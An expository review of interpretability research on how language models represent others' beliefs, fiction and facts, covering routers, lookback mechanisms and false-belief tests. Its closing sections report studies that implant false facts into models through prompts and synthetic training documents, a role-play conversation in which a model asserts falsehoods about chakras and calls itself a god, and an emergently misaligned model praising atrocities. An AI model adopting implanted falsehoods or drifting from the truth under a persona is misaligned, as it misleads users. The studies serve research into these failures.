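Steele and colleagues also copied a belief router into a question that was already about Anna's belief, which should leave the answer unchanged. In the Qwen models this disrupted some answers, which they traced to second texts that gave slightly unusual activations. In Mistral it preserved 67% of answers, hardly more than the 63% preserved when they copied a random slice. The 100% flip rates therefore show what the routers can do under a somewhat artificial intervention, and the deletions are better evidence of what they do in ordinary runs.

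### Fiction, hypotheticals and yesterday

Leslie thought pretence and belief reports use the same kind of representation. Steele and colleagues ask a similar question about language models in a companion paper. They start from a dispute in linguistics. Formal theories of meaning treat beliefs, hypotheticals, fiction and the past separately, because different inferences hold in each. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that they all involve the same operation, in which a speaker opens a "mental space" and gives things different properties inside it.

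The texts say, for example, that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. Other versions replace the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, yesterday, a possibility, a report of what someone said or a clause such as "if things were different". Steele and colleagues trained a router on one kind of context and used it unchanged on the others. They measured its success with a transfer index:

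T = (f_across − f_random) / (f_within − f_random)

Here *f* is the share of answers that change. The three terms stand for a router used on a new kind of context, a random slice of the same size, and a router used on the kind of context it was trained on. An index of 1 means the router works as well on the new kind of context as on the kind it was trained on, and 0 means it does no better than the random slice.

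Routers always worked on their own kind of context, and random slices changed 28% to 38% of answers. The index was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3 are close enough to it that some of their individual runs fell below, but all the figures are far above chance.

In these experiments, the evidence for a mechanism is how far a result exceeds the random baseline. In another test on Qwen2.5-3B, copying a single random direction from a text about a painting changed 58% of answers, and a direction that the experimenters built by hand also changed 58%. A learned direction changed 88%, and four learned directions changed all of them.

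This only partly supports Leslie. Belief and fiction do use a common format, but none of the texts involves pretending. The closest cases are pictures and stories, and routers trained on paintings transferred worst. The sharing also extends well beyond states of mind, since a router trained on the past controlled answers about the future in 81% to 90% of cases.

That breadth fits Cosmides and Tooby's scope syntax better, since its marks cover times and places as well as people. The models group similar contexts together. Probes that distinguish contexts transfer better between two kinds of fiction, or two kinds of time, than across groups. But belief is no further from hypotheticals than from the other contexts.

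The experiments also test only part of the match that Leslie saw between pretence and belief. The colour texts involve just one of his three oddities, that a report of a belief can be true whatever colour the cup is. As Steele and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't test opacity, which means that someone can believe something about the prime minister without believing it about Mrs Thatcher. None of the texts describes a thing that doesn't exist, either.

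Another problem is that all three models have only about three billion parameters. According to their paper on belief and reality, a Qwen model of that size could not reliably separate the two when the text gave a colour for each. The examples that brought the seven-billion-parameter version up to 95% led the smaller one to answer by the order of the clauses. The transfer results show that small models use a similar format for many contexts, but not that this format is what lets a larger model distinguish Anna's belief from the facts. A router for paintings provides a partial link, since it worked in Qwen models of three, seven and fourteen billion parameters and rarely brought in a colour from the other text.

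If belief and fiction can share a router, it is unclear how a model would answer when a text contains both, with Anna believing that the cup is blue while a painting shows it green. Steele and colleagues have not established whether the routers for two such contexts are separate. They did test combined contexts, such as "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" alongside what she believes now. Her past and present beliefs had separate routers, and neither did any of the other's work, but both used the same value slot. Cosmides and Tooby would expect this, since they thought a mind needs a tag for when someone believed something as well as for who did. The same pattern appeared for a photograph inside a painting and for a painting inside a belief. (Beliefs about other people's beliefs raise further problems.)

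Even the models' answers were unreliable for one kind of combination. When a text said that someone *might* believe the cup was one colour and actually believed it was another, the models often gave the actual belief both when asked what the person might believe and when asked what the person did believe.

### A separate estimate for each agent

A network could also keep people's views apart by giving each person a separate region of its activations. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) found something like this in small transformers trained on artificial data. Two simple automata produced the data by responding to each other's outputs. Each had a hidden state that affected its next output, and the network had to predict the outputs of both.

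An ideal observer would keep a probability for every possible hidden state of each automaton. Ehrlich and colleagues could read these probabilities almost perfectly from the trained network. Each automaton's probabilities were in their own part of the residual stream. When they replaced one automaton's part with the activations for a different history, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict from that combination of histories.

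Separate regions also use fewer dimensions. In a game of telephone among *N* automata with nine combined states each, a joint description needs 9^N − 1 dimensions, while separate descriptions need 8N. For three automata, that is 728 compared with 24. The networks used close to the smaller number of dimensions.

The probabilities that Ehrlich and colleagues call beliefs are the network's own estimates about each automaton. Nothing in the data has a false belief for the network to attribute. Estimating that Anna is probably in the kitchen is different from representing where Anna thinks the cup is. The separation also depended on seeing both automata's outputs. When the researchers hid one automaton's outputs, the estimates became entangled and took up more dimensions. People trying to work out what someone else thinks also usually see only part of what that person sees and does.

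No one has yet looked for this arrangement in ordinary language models. It need not conflict with a shared value slot. A network that must predict every automaton at every step benefits from keeping all its estimates up to date, whereas a model that reads about Anna's cup needs the colour only when a question depends on it.

### Closer to a tag than to a quotation

Leslie's decoupling begins with a quoted copy. The companion paper suggests that language models don't keep one.

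Steele and colleagues gave two small models texts about two objects, each with a real colour and a painted one. When the text later mentioned one of the objects again, a probe could find that object's colours in the activations, but only seven to nine percentage points better than it could find the other object's colours. That difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The models seem to go back to the original sentence when they need a colour, rather than carry "the cup is blue in the painting" forward as a unit. "Slot" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because it suggests a place where the value is kept until it's needed.

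This is more like a tag than a quotation, because the sentence about Anna occurs once in the text and something determines when the model uses it. The selection happens at the question, so the router also matches Leslie's later selection process better than his quotation marks. Reality is the default in that process, and the models gave the real colour for 75% to 100% of the bare questions ("The cup is"). This is weak evidence of a default, though, because the real colour is also the correct completion.

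These experiments do not test Leslie's claim that conclusions keep the mark of their premises. The companion paper includes a reasoning task in which objects of some colours go to Anna and the others go to Ben. The slices that control the colour a model reports differ from those that control the conclusion it draws from that colour. But each text gives the object only one colour, in one context, so there is no second context for a conclusion to leak into.

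A proper test would add a rule to the original story, such as that blue cups are for guests. The model should infer that Anna thinks the cup is for guests, but not that the real, red cup is for guests. An experimenter could then check whether the router that selects "blue" also selects "for guests". Large models can already work out the colours in a painting from a rule. Even with eight objects at once, the better ones got 90% to 100% right, while a Llama model with eight billion parameters got only 31%. These results show that some models can draw conclusions about a non-actual context, but they don't show how the models keep those conclusions separate from the facts.

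The deletions are the best reason to doubt that Anna's "blue" is in anything like quotation marks. In Leslie's theory, the marks are attached to the content and stop it from counting as a fact even when nothing selects it. If selection failed, a child might give the wrong answer about Sally, but she would not start to believe that the marble was in the basket. When Steele and colleagues removed the reality router, the models gave Anna's colour as the cup's real colour, and nothing in the stored "blue" prevented this.

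## Whether transformers work out beliefs from what a person could see

When a text states that Anna believes the cup is blue, a model can get her belief from that sentence. Children who take the Sally-Anne test aren't told what Sally believes, so they have to work it out from what she did and saw.

### What would count as understanding a belief

In Perner's strict sense, a child understands Sally's mistaken belief when the child sees it as Sally's failed attempt to represent the real situation. A model with anything comparable should work out a person's belief from what that person saw, heard or did, and revise the attributed belief when the person's access to information changes. The beliefs it attributes should sometimes be false. It should also be able to repeat the step to work out what Anne thinks Sally believes.

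Finally, it should treat a belief differently from a painting or a past state. A painting of a blue cup isn't mistaken if the cup is really red, and people who know it is a painting don't go looking for a blue cup. This is the hardest requirement to meet, given that routers in small models work on both beliefs and paintings.

### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how models derive beliefs. In one of its stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must output what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person has no belief about it.

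Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer in two lookups:

1. While reading the story, the model gives each character, object and drink an *ordering identifier*, which records only whether it came first or second. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first of their kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of the identifiers for Carla and the cup. These copies work as an *address*. Next to them it stores the identifier "second drink".
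3. At the question, the model copies the identifiers for Carla and the cup to the last token, where they work as a *pointer*.
4. Attention heads match the pointer to the address at "coffee" and bring back "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
5. "Second drink" now works as a pointer itself. Other heads match it to the word "coffee" and bring back the word. This is the *answer lookback*.

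The matching uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention. The weight that a head at token *t* gives to an earlier token *s* is proportional to

exp(q_t · k_s / √d),

where q_t is a linear function of the activations at *t*, k_s is a different linear function of those at *s*, and *d* is the number of dimensions. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical, as long as these functions turn them into vectors with a large product.

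The right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown", because no drink has an address for both Bob and the cup.

### Evidence for the two lookups

The best evidence is an intervention in which Prakash and colleagues combined activations from two stories, and Llama-3-70B gave an answer it would not give for either story alone. The model read the original story and a question whose correct answer was "coffee". In a second story, Carla came first and the drinks were different, so the correct answer to the same question was "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first.

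Copying activations from layers after the 56th made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then those activations held the word itself. Copying from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", because the second story's pointer meant "first drink" and the first drink in the original story was beer. The model could not have made this error if it had carried the word "tea" forward from the start.

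The experimenters used other swaps to locate the earlier steps. When they swapped the identifiers stored at the two drink words, the model chose the other drink, with the strongest effect in layers 33 to 38. Changing the identifiers at the names and containers did not change the answer by itself, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. It did change the answer when the experimenters held the activations at the drink words fixed.

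Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern, although the experimenters swapped only whole activation vectors in those models, not narrower slices. Only these three of the 15 models scored above 80% both with and without information about who could see whom.

The lookback may explain how attention heads find "blue" for Anna and "red" for reality when both colours use the same value slot. The address is stored with the content and affects what the model retrieves, so it is more like a mark on the content than anything Steele and colleagues found in the slot. But the address records that Carla handled the coffee, so the model could also use it to answer who poured the coffee.

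### When one character can see the other

Some versions of the story add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob should then know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues found a third lookup for these cases, the *visibility lookback*.

The model forms an identifier for the relation between the two characters at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another moves to later tokens as a pointer. The experimenters copied activations from a story in which a character could see the other's actions into one in which she couldn't, to test whether the model's answer would change from "unknown" to the name of a drink. It changed when they copied at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23, or at the question after layer 31. Between those ranges, it changed only when they copied at both places, as one would expect if the address and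 the pointer had to match.

It is less certain what this lookup retrieves. It may retrieve the identifier of the character being watched, so that a search for what Bob believes also covers what Carla did. Prakash and colleagues say that stories with two characters can't settle this, and none of their models consistently solved the visibility questions in stories with three.

The experiments make the task easier for the models in two ways. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, so a model doesn't have to know this already. The main stories also leave out false beliefs, which Perner's theory is mainly about. Carla, for example, may not know about the beer, but she has no false belief about it.

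Prakash and colleagues ran a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, using stories in which people do hold false beliefs. Swapping activations between a version where a character saw a change and a version where she missed it made the model choose the wrong answer from the story's two possible answers. The swap worked at layers similar to those in the first experiment, but largely different parts of the activations carried the information. The model seems to follow the same procedure in both sets of stories without using one fixed mechanism, though Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

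### Swapping who saw what

Steele and colleagues tested whether models track who has access to a fact, using texts that state no rule about access. In a typical text, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". They then changed only which painter Carol saw.

The answer changed to the other painter's colour in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B, with 200 items per model. When a text simply stated what someone believed, adding a clause about who saw whom left the answer unchanged in every Qwen case and 95% of Mistral cases. So the models used what Carol saw only when they had to work out her belief.

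The painters appeared in random order. If Carol saw only the first one, her belief was out of date, and if she saw only the last one, it was true. A model that always treated her belief as false would fail about half the items. Models with seven billion parameters did well in both orders.

The model could instead be finding the name after "sees" and reporting the colour in that person's sentence, without connecting seeing with believing. An experimenter could check this by writing that Carol *likes* Anna but not Ben. If the model still gave Anna's colour, the 99% would be evidence only of name-matching.

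Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Steele and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini what colour someone believed something to be, then had a painter change it. The model gave the new colour as the person's belief 91% of the time when the person saw the change, and the old colour 84% of the time when they didn't. When the text restated the original belief after a change the person had seen, the model always went back to the old colour. It looks as if the model revises the belief it attributes as evidence comes in, but the researchers had access only to its answers, not its activations.

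The models largely use the same value slot for beliefs they derive and beliefs the text states. In the models without instruction training, a slice trained on one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other. Steele and colleagues suggest that a visibility lookback puts the derived value in the slot. They haven't located that step in the network, so the connection between the lookback and the slot is still a hypothesis.

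### Beliefs about beliefs

Steele and colleagues tested nested beliefs with texts in which Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. The model had to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". Models that had not been trained to follow instructions failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, usually by giving the real colour. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% before instruction training and 94% after.

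Instruction training may not have created the ability. The models with seven and 14 billion parameters that had no instruction training scored 99% and 100% when a prompt led them through the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it.

A model could also answer the question correctly every time by ignoring "Anna thinks" and reporting Ben's belief. An instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 88% on the colour version, but between 57% and 65% when the story was about an object that someone had moved. It mostly chose between the two places by the order in which the story mentioned them.

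Swaps in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B showed that nested beliefs use the ordinary value slot. A slice trained on simple beliefs had 90% of its usual effect on nested ones, and a slice trained on nested beliefs had 100% of its usual effect on simple ones. This is unsurprising, since the slot is also used for reality and paintings. The experimenters tested the base version of Qwen2.5-14B on texts with a third colour, so that what Anna thought Ben believed differed from what he actually believed. In these tests, the nested belief had its own router. The router for simple beliefs had no effect on questions about nested beliefs, and vice versa.

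Each result comes from a single model. Together they suggest that the model selects "what Anna thinks Ben thinks" as a separate perspective rather than applying one "thinks" router twice. Someone who understands belief can in principle keep adding levels, but a model that needs a new router for each level might run out of routers. A photograph inside a painting also has its own router, so the model doesn't nest only beliefs this way.

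### The transparent bag

If models understand how access to facts leads to beliefs, small changes to a familiar story shouldn't confuse them. Keller and Eisenmann describe the best-known test of this, by Tomer Ullman in 2023. He started with a task in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and should therefore think it contains chocolate. He then made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn. In many examples, GPT-3.5 solved the original task but still attributed the false belief when the bag was transparent.

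Keller and Eisenmann also report a later finding that many such errors come from models' limited understanding of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A model that doesn't work out that people can see through the bag will attribute the wrong belief to them, however well it understands beliefs.

In another variant, the bag is still opaque, but someone trustworthy tells Sam that it contains popcorn. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) points out that Sam should now believe the testimony over the label. To get this right, a model has to consider everything Sam has seen and heard and how much she would trust each source. The lookback experiments cover only what characters do and see.

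### Forty-one models and the wine in the fridge

GPT-3.5 is an old model that only its maker can inspect. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with public weights, from five families, on 192 versions of 12 stories. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The text then stops at "David thinks the wine is in the" or partway through a sentence about where he goes to get it. The paper compares the probabilities each model gave to the garage and the fridge.

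Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The best model got 74.5% of the passages right and the average model got 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Human participants got about 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

These scores are much lower than those on Steele and colleagues' texts, perhaps partly because those texts state who saw whom. Here the model has to infer from David's trip out for snacks that he doesn't know about the move. The models seem better at using a statement of what a person could see than at working it out themselves.

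Both models and people were also more likely to choose the original, outdated place when the sentence said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere than when it described where he looked. English speakers often use "thinks" when they suspect that somebody is wrong, so readers may take the word as a hint that David is mistaken. The size of this effect in people was in the middle of the models' range. What David had seen affected people's answers more than any model's.

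### How the ability develops in training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the same stories to models saved at different points in training. The Pythia models, which were trained on much less text than the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance at every size. Among the OLMo 2 models, only those with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in the first stage of training.

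Even then, the models did better than chance on false beliefs only when the question used the word "thinks". When they had to say where David would go for the wine, they did worse than chance because they favoured its real location. Three-year-olds make the same kind of error about Sally. The 13-billion-parameter model did considerably better on this kind of question after later stages of training.

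The same model made a stranger error about Marta, who knew where the wine was because she had moved it herself. When asked where Marta "thinks" the wine is, the model wrongly favoured the garage, and it was more likely to make this mistake when David held a false belief. Late in training, its accuracy suddenly fell on questions about what David "thinks" in cases where he had watched the move.

In all these cases, the model seems to associate "thinks" with the object's old location, no matter whose belief it is. Fabricius suspected that children use a similar shortcut. A model that uses this shortcut would do well on standard false-belief stories but badly on stories in which people know the facts, so studies need to include both.

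Rivière and colleagues also tested models on the facts of the story. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to say where the object started and ended before it succeeded on false beliefs, as one would expect if the beliefs depend on the facts. But it couldn't reliably say who had first put the object away, which is odd because this was David, the character whose false belief it tracked best. In the lookback account, the model's answer about David's belief depends on a link between him and the place where he put the object. A model with a working link like this should be able to name him.

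### Larger and newer models

Simple tests no longer separate the larger models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on Steele and colleagues' questions about what Carol saw.

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding method, asking models to list what every character in a story believes and then label beliefs in several ways. One label was for access, meaning whether the information was private, shared or public. Across ten models, accuracy on this label ranged from 56% to 75%. GPT-5 scored 67%, although it was right 95% of the time about how deeply a belief was nested.

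Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but still treated a character as knowing about an event that happened while she was away. The labels may account for part of the difficulty, since people can reasonably disagree about what counts as shared or public. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the reference labels, after matching human annotators on 94% of labels in a sample of 21 stories. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may underestimate what current models can do.

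*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to give others particular beliefs. Every model did better at goals about the state of the world than at goals about beliefs. Older models had extra trouble with beliefs about beliefs, but newer ones handled them as well as simple beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, says frontier models match people on many tests but remain sensitive to simple changes, and that a model that can state what someone believes doesn't always act accordingly.

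### Superman and Clark Kent

Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero but may not believe that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. Leslie found this opacity in both belief reports and pretence.

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) includes a short proof of why opacity is a challenge. Suppose every expression has the same meaning wherever it occurs, and a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Then if "Superman" and "Clark Kent" mean the same man, swapping the names could never change a sentence's meaning. In an opaque context, swapping them can change it, so a language with such contexts must have expressions whose meaning depends on context. The paper also reports tests of language models of the time, which did not represent opacity well.

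Those models are now very old, and the lookback experiments don't address the question, because each object has a single name. In Perner's experiment with Susi, a ball is also a rattle. A similar test could be revealing, because the result might depend on how a model assigns ordering identifiers to the two names. If it gave "the ball" and "the rattle" separate identifiers, it might correctly say that someone who doesn't know they are the same thing has a belief about only one of them. But, like many of the children in the experiment, it might say the same about Susi, who does know. If it gave both names one identifier, it would wrongly attribute beliefs about both to people who don't know. To get both cases right, it would have to track which identifiers each person connects. The test would need new names, because training data includes a great deal about familiar examples such as Lois Lane.

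### Misrepresentation or an index

The case that models understand misrepresentation rests on how well their answers follow the evidence available to each person. Changing what Carol saw changes the belief they attribute to her, whether that belief is true or false. GPT-4o-mini updated a belief when the believer saw new evidence and usually kept it when she didn't. Because the colour in Anna's belief and the real colour use the same value slot, a model could in principle compare them and find her belief wrong. If people also show the "thinks" bias, the bias alone can't prove that models don't understand belief.

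On the other reading, the model keeps an index that files each fact under the people who took part in it or saw it, and it looks up the right entry when a question names someone. This would be enough to produce every causal result so far. Carol's belief is false when the fact filed under her name is out of date, but no step has to represent it as false. An index would also explain why paintings and beliefs can share a router, since a painting can be an entry like any other. The model's errors about Marta and its trouble predicting where David will go are easier to explain if it retrieves an entry than if it understands that people act on what they believe.

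For the open models researchers have examined, the index is the better-supported explanation because it requires fewer assumptions and accounts for more of the mistakes. The largest models are harder to judge because they make fewer of these mistakes and outside researchers can't inspect their activations.

A story with a camera could help to test whether a model represents believing as more than an entry in an index. Suppose Carol photographs the cup while it is blue and leaves before Ben paints it red. Her belief and her photograph now both represent the cup as blue, and an index could store them in the same way. When she comes back and sees the cup, her belief should change to red but the photograph should stay blue. Before she comes back, she should ask for the blue cup, but not if someone has told her about the new paint, even if she is holding the photograph. Researchers could run these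 stories on an open model and then swap the router for the photograph with the one for her belief. If the model represents believing as more than an index entry, the swap should change what it predicts Carol will do as well as the colour it reports.

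## Whether attributed and played beliefs leak into what the model treats as true

In the stories about Anna's cup, a model can learn the cup's real colour only from the prompt. But it has already learned many facts about the world in training, including that the Earth goes round the Sun. When a text describes someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, or a user asks the model to play such a person, that person's view competes with what the model learned.

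Nichols and Stich's boxes suggest that a model that separates its own beliefs from those it attributes or plays should be able to use the same content, such as *The Sun goes round the Earth*, as a fact in one setting and as someone's mistaken belief in another. If the two uses rely on different parts of the network, an experimenter should be able to damage either part and leave the other working. Separation also requires quarantine, which means that a belief the model has reported or acted out doesn't change what it says and does afterwards.

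### Switching off attention heads

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system of AI agents that devises and runs its own experiments on language models. One of its projects tested models on ordinary facts with three types of question:

- *World knowledge*: the model completes "The 2026 World Cup final is held in". The right answer is New Jersey.
- *Attributed belief*: the text first says that James believes the final is held in Los Angeles. The model then completes "James thinks the final is held in".
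- *Personal belief*: the text says the same about James, but the model completes "In reality, the final is held in".

The last of these names is misleading because the question is about a fact, not about anyone's beliefs. A distraction comes before the question, but the right answer is again New Jersey.

To find the attention heads that matter for each type of question, the system estimated how sensitive the right answer is to each weight in the network. The score for a weight θ is the average, over all questions of that type, of

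(∂s/∂θ)²

where *s* is the log-probability of the right answer. The system added up the scores within each head, set aside the heads that mattered most for plain world knowledge, and switched off the best remaining candidates. In Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, this had the following effects:

| Heads switched off | Correct about what James believes | Correct about reality, despite James |
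|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% |

The test compares the probabilities of two answers, so guessing would score 50%, and the low scores are well below that. Without the head in layer 4, the model tended to give the true answer as James's belief, while without the other three heads, it tended to give James's belief as the truth. Switching off random heads made little difference, and the model remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text.

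Each ability can therefore be damaged while the other survives, as we would expect if they had separate functional roles. But the two sets of heads also work against each other, since removing the three heads that support the factual answer made the model better at reporting James's belief. One head seems to copy the answer from the text, while the others suppress it in favour of what the model learned in training. If so, the model has to quarantine James's belief afresh for every question, and when it fails to, it states that belief as fact.

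The division is less neat in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, there were 25 candidate heads for the factual answer instead of three.

### Copying from the prompt

The head in layer 4 may have nothing to do with belief. In the question about James, Los Angeles is the only place the text mentions, and the words before the gap almost repeat the sentence that mentions Los Angeles. An *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current words and copies what came next, could produce the correct answer without representing that James believes anything. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reviews earlier work on such heads and on others that affect whether a model follows the prompt or its stored knowledge when the two conflict.

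Copying would also explain the perfect score after the three heads were removed, because nothing was left to compete with the word in the prompt. An experimenter could rule out copying by adding a second believer, so that James thinks the final is in Los Angeles and Mary thinks it is in Dallas. Steele and colleagues put two colours in their stories for the same reason.

The order in which the abilities appear during training also fits the copying explanation. Pythia-1B was already good at questions about James's belief after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, while its ability to give the fact despite James's belief grew slowly over the rest of training. Children develop these abilities in the opposite order. They can say where Sally's marble really is before they can say where she will look for it.

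In Rivière and colleagues' stories, where the model had to infer the belief, the largest model learned the facts first. So language models don't necessarily understand belief before they understand reality. The order seems to depend on whether the answer is in the prompt.

### When the facts override a stated belief

Larger models have the opposite problem from Pythia-1B. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro multiple-choice versions of the questions, using only facts that each model reliably knew. All three gave the factual answer at least 99.6% of the time, whatever the character believed. They scored only 49%, 55% and 69%, respectively, on questions about the character's belief.

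These scores are surprisingly low, since even small models can identify what colour Anna thinks her cup is. The difference may be that a model has no prior information about Anna's cup. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, examined what goes wrong when a model already has the facts. They gave ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but the models were 28 percentage points less accurate when X was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember that X", while with "I seriously doubt that X" the models were more accurate when X was false.

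Many of the models tried to check whether X was true instead of answering the question they were asked. This happened in 43% of the answers in a sample of their written reasoning. When X was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, while telling them to check lowered it to 37%.

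So the models could usually report the belief once it was clear the user wanted that. Much of the error comes from a habit of correcting people, which is often useful, though a psychologist would class the error as egocentric interference. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models, so it's only a guess that the same habit explains the scores of GPT-5.4 and the others.

Nguyen and Salim also reduced the attention from the answer to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy about the user's false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

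### Speaking as someone else

When a model reports James's belief, his name in the sentence marks the belief as his rather than as fact, but when the model role-plays as James, its lines usually contain no such marker.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested what this does to a truth probe in Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters. They asked it yes-or-no questions and recorded its activations at the answer. They did this for both answers to every question, whichever one the model would have chosen. If φ is the probe's score for an answer, with higher scores meaning "true", the result for a set of questions is the margin

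M = Σ [φ(correct answer) − φ(wrong answer)].

A positive margin means that the probe still ranks the correct answers higher. A negative one means that the ranking has turned over.

Lampinen and colleagues' first probe failed when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model began to give wrong answers on purpose. The margin turned negative, apparently because the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore trained a second probe that also had to find the true answers on opposite day.

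They then replayed two long conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model comes to describe itself as conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each conversation, the second probe still ranked answers to general science questions correctly, but it reversed the correct ranking for questions about the conversation's topic. The chakra conversation is the clearer case, because the right answers about consciousness are disputed.

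The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. After the same conversation, accuracy also fell from 90% to 63% on questions unrelated to chakras such as "Are you a large language model?"

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's ranking swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The ranking barely moved after Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma, but still much less than after the conversations. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the ranking moved partway back.

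They conclude that the changes follow the role the model is playing and are not a deeper change in its knowledge. That is plausible, because it would be odd to call something a belief if it reversed every time the other side spoke. But the probe was supposed to measure what the model takes to be true, whatever it is saying. Either the probe doesn't measure that, or the model has no settled view on these topics.

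The contrast with the stories suggests that a clear fictional frame keeps false statements from affecting what the model treats as true. In a story, the model's false statements are marked as fiction, whereas in the chakra conversation it plainly asserted falsehoods in its own turn.

### Testing how deep a belief goes

If probe scores can follow a role, other evidence has to show whether the model treats the content as a belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, devised a set of tests for this, to find out whether a model really comes to believe a false fact that researchers have implanted in it. One of their facts was that people should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They looked for three things:

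- *Generality*: does the model use the fact when nobody mentions it? They asked for the code for a smart oven, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.
- *Robustness*: does the model keep to the fact when someone attacks it? A second model argued against it over four turns, for example.
- *Internal representation*: do truth probes score the false fact as true?

These are roughly the causes and effects that would put a representation in the Belief Box. A belief guides action even in unexpected situations, and a person doesn't drop it at the first sign of disapproval.

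The tests can give different results. Slocum and colleagues put the false fact in a persuasive system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The model used the fact widely, and the probes scored it as true and the real fact as false, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Models that they had trained on thousands of invented documents containing the fact usually held on to it, except when it contradicted something basic, such as the law of gravity. A reversed probe score may therefore reflect only a temporary supposition that the model drops under pressure.

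### Fifteen people from the past

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied similar tests to role-play. Their 15 characters included Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, along with invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". They compared these with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

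They put Llama 3.3 70B into character in several ways. They used a system prompt describing the person's era, style and knowledge, or began the conversation with up to 32 biographical facts in the first person. In *persona fine-tuning*, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. In *character training*, they wrote a short description of the person's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained it on reflections about itself as that person.

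The model identified itself as the right person every time with a system prompt and 98% of the time with persona fine-tuning. With biographical facts, it did so only about half the time, mostly for famous people.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested robustness by presenting one of the false statements as the model's own reply and responding, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They tested generality by asking a further question whose answer depended on the statement. They also measured how far training moved probe scores, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. For comparison, they included an *emergently misaligned* model, which behaves badly in unrelated areas after being trained on something narrow and harmful, in this case bad medical advice.

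| Llama 3.3 70B after | Probe shift towards "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 to +0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe figures aren't strictly comparable. The range for character training comes from measuring, at two layers, how much further the character's beliefs moved than the matched falsehoods did. By that measure, the figure for persona fine-tuning is about zero. The figure for emergent misalignment covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

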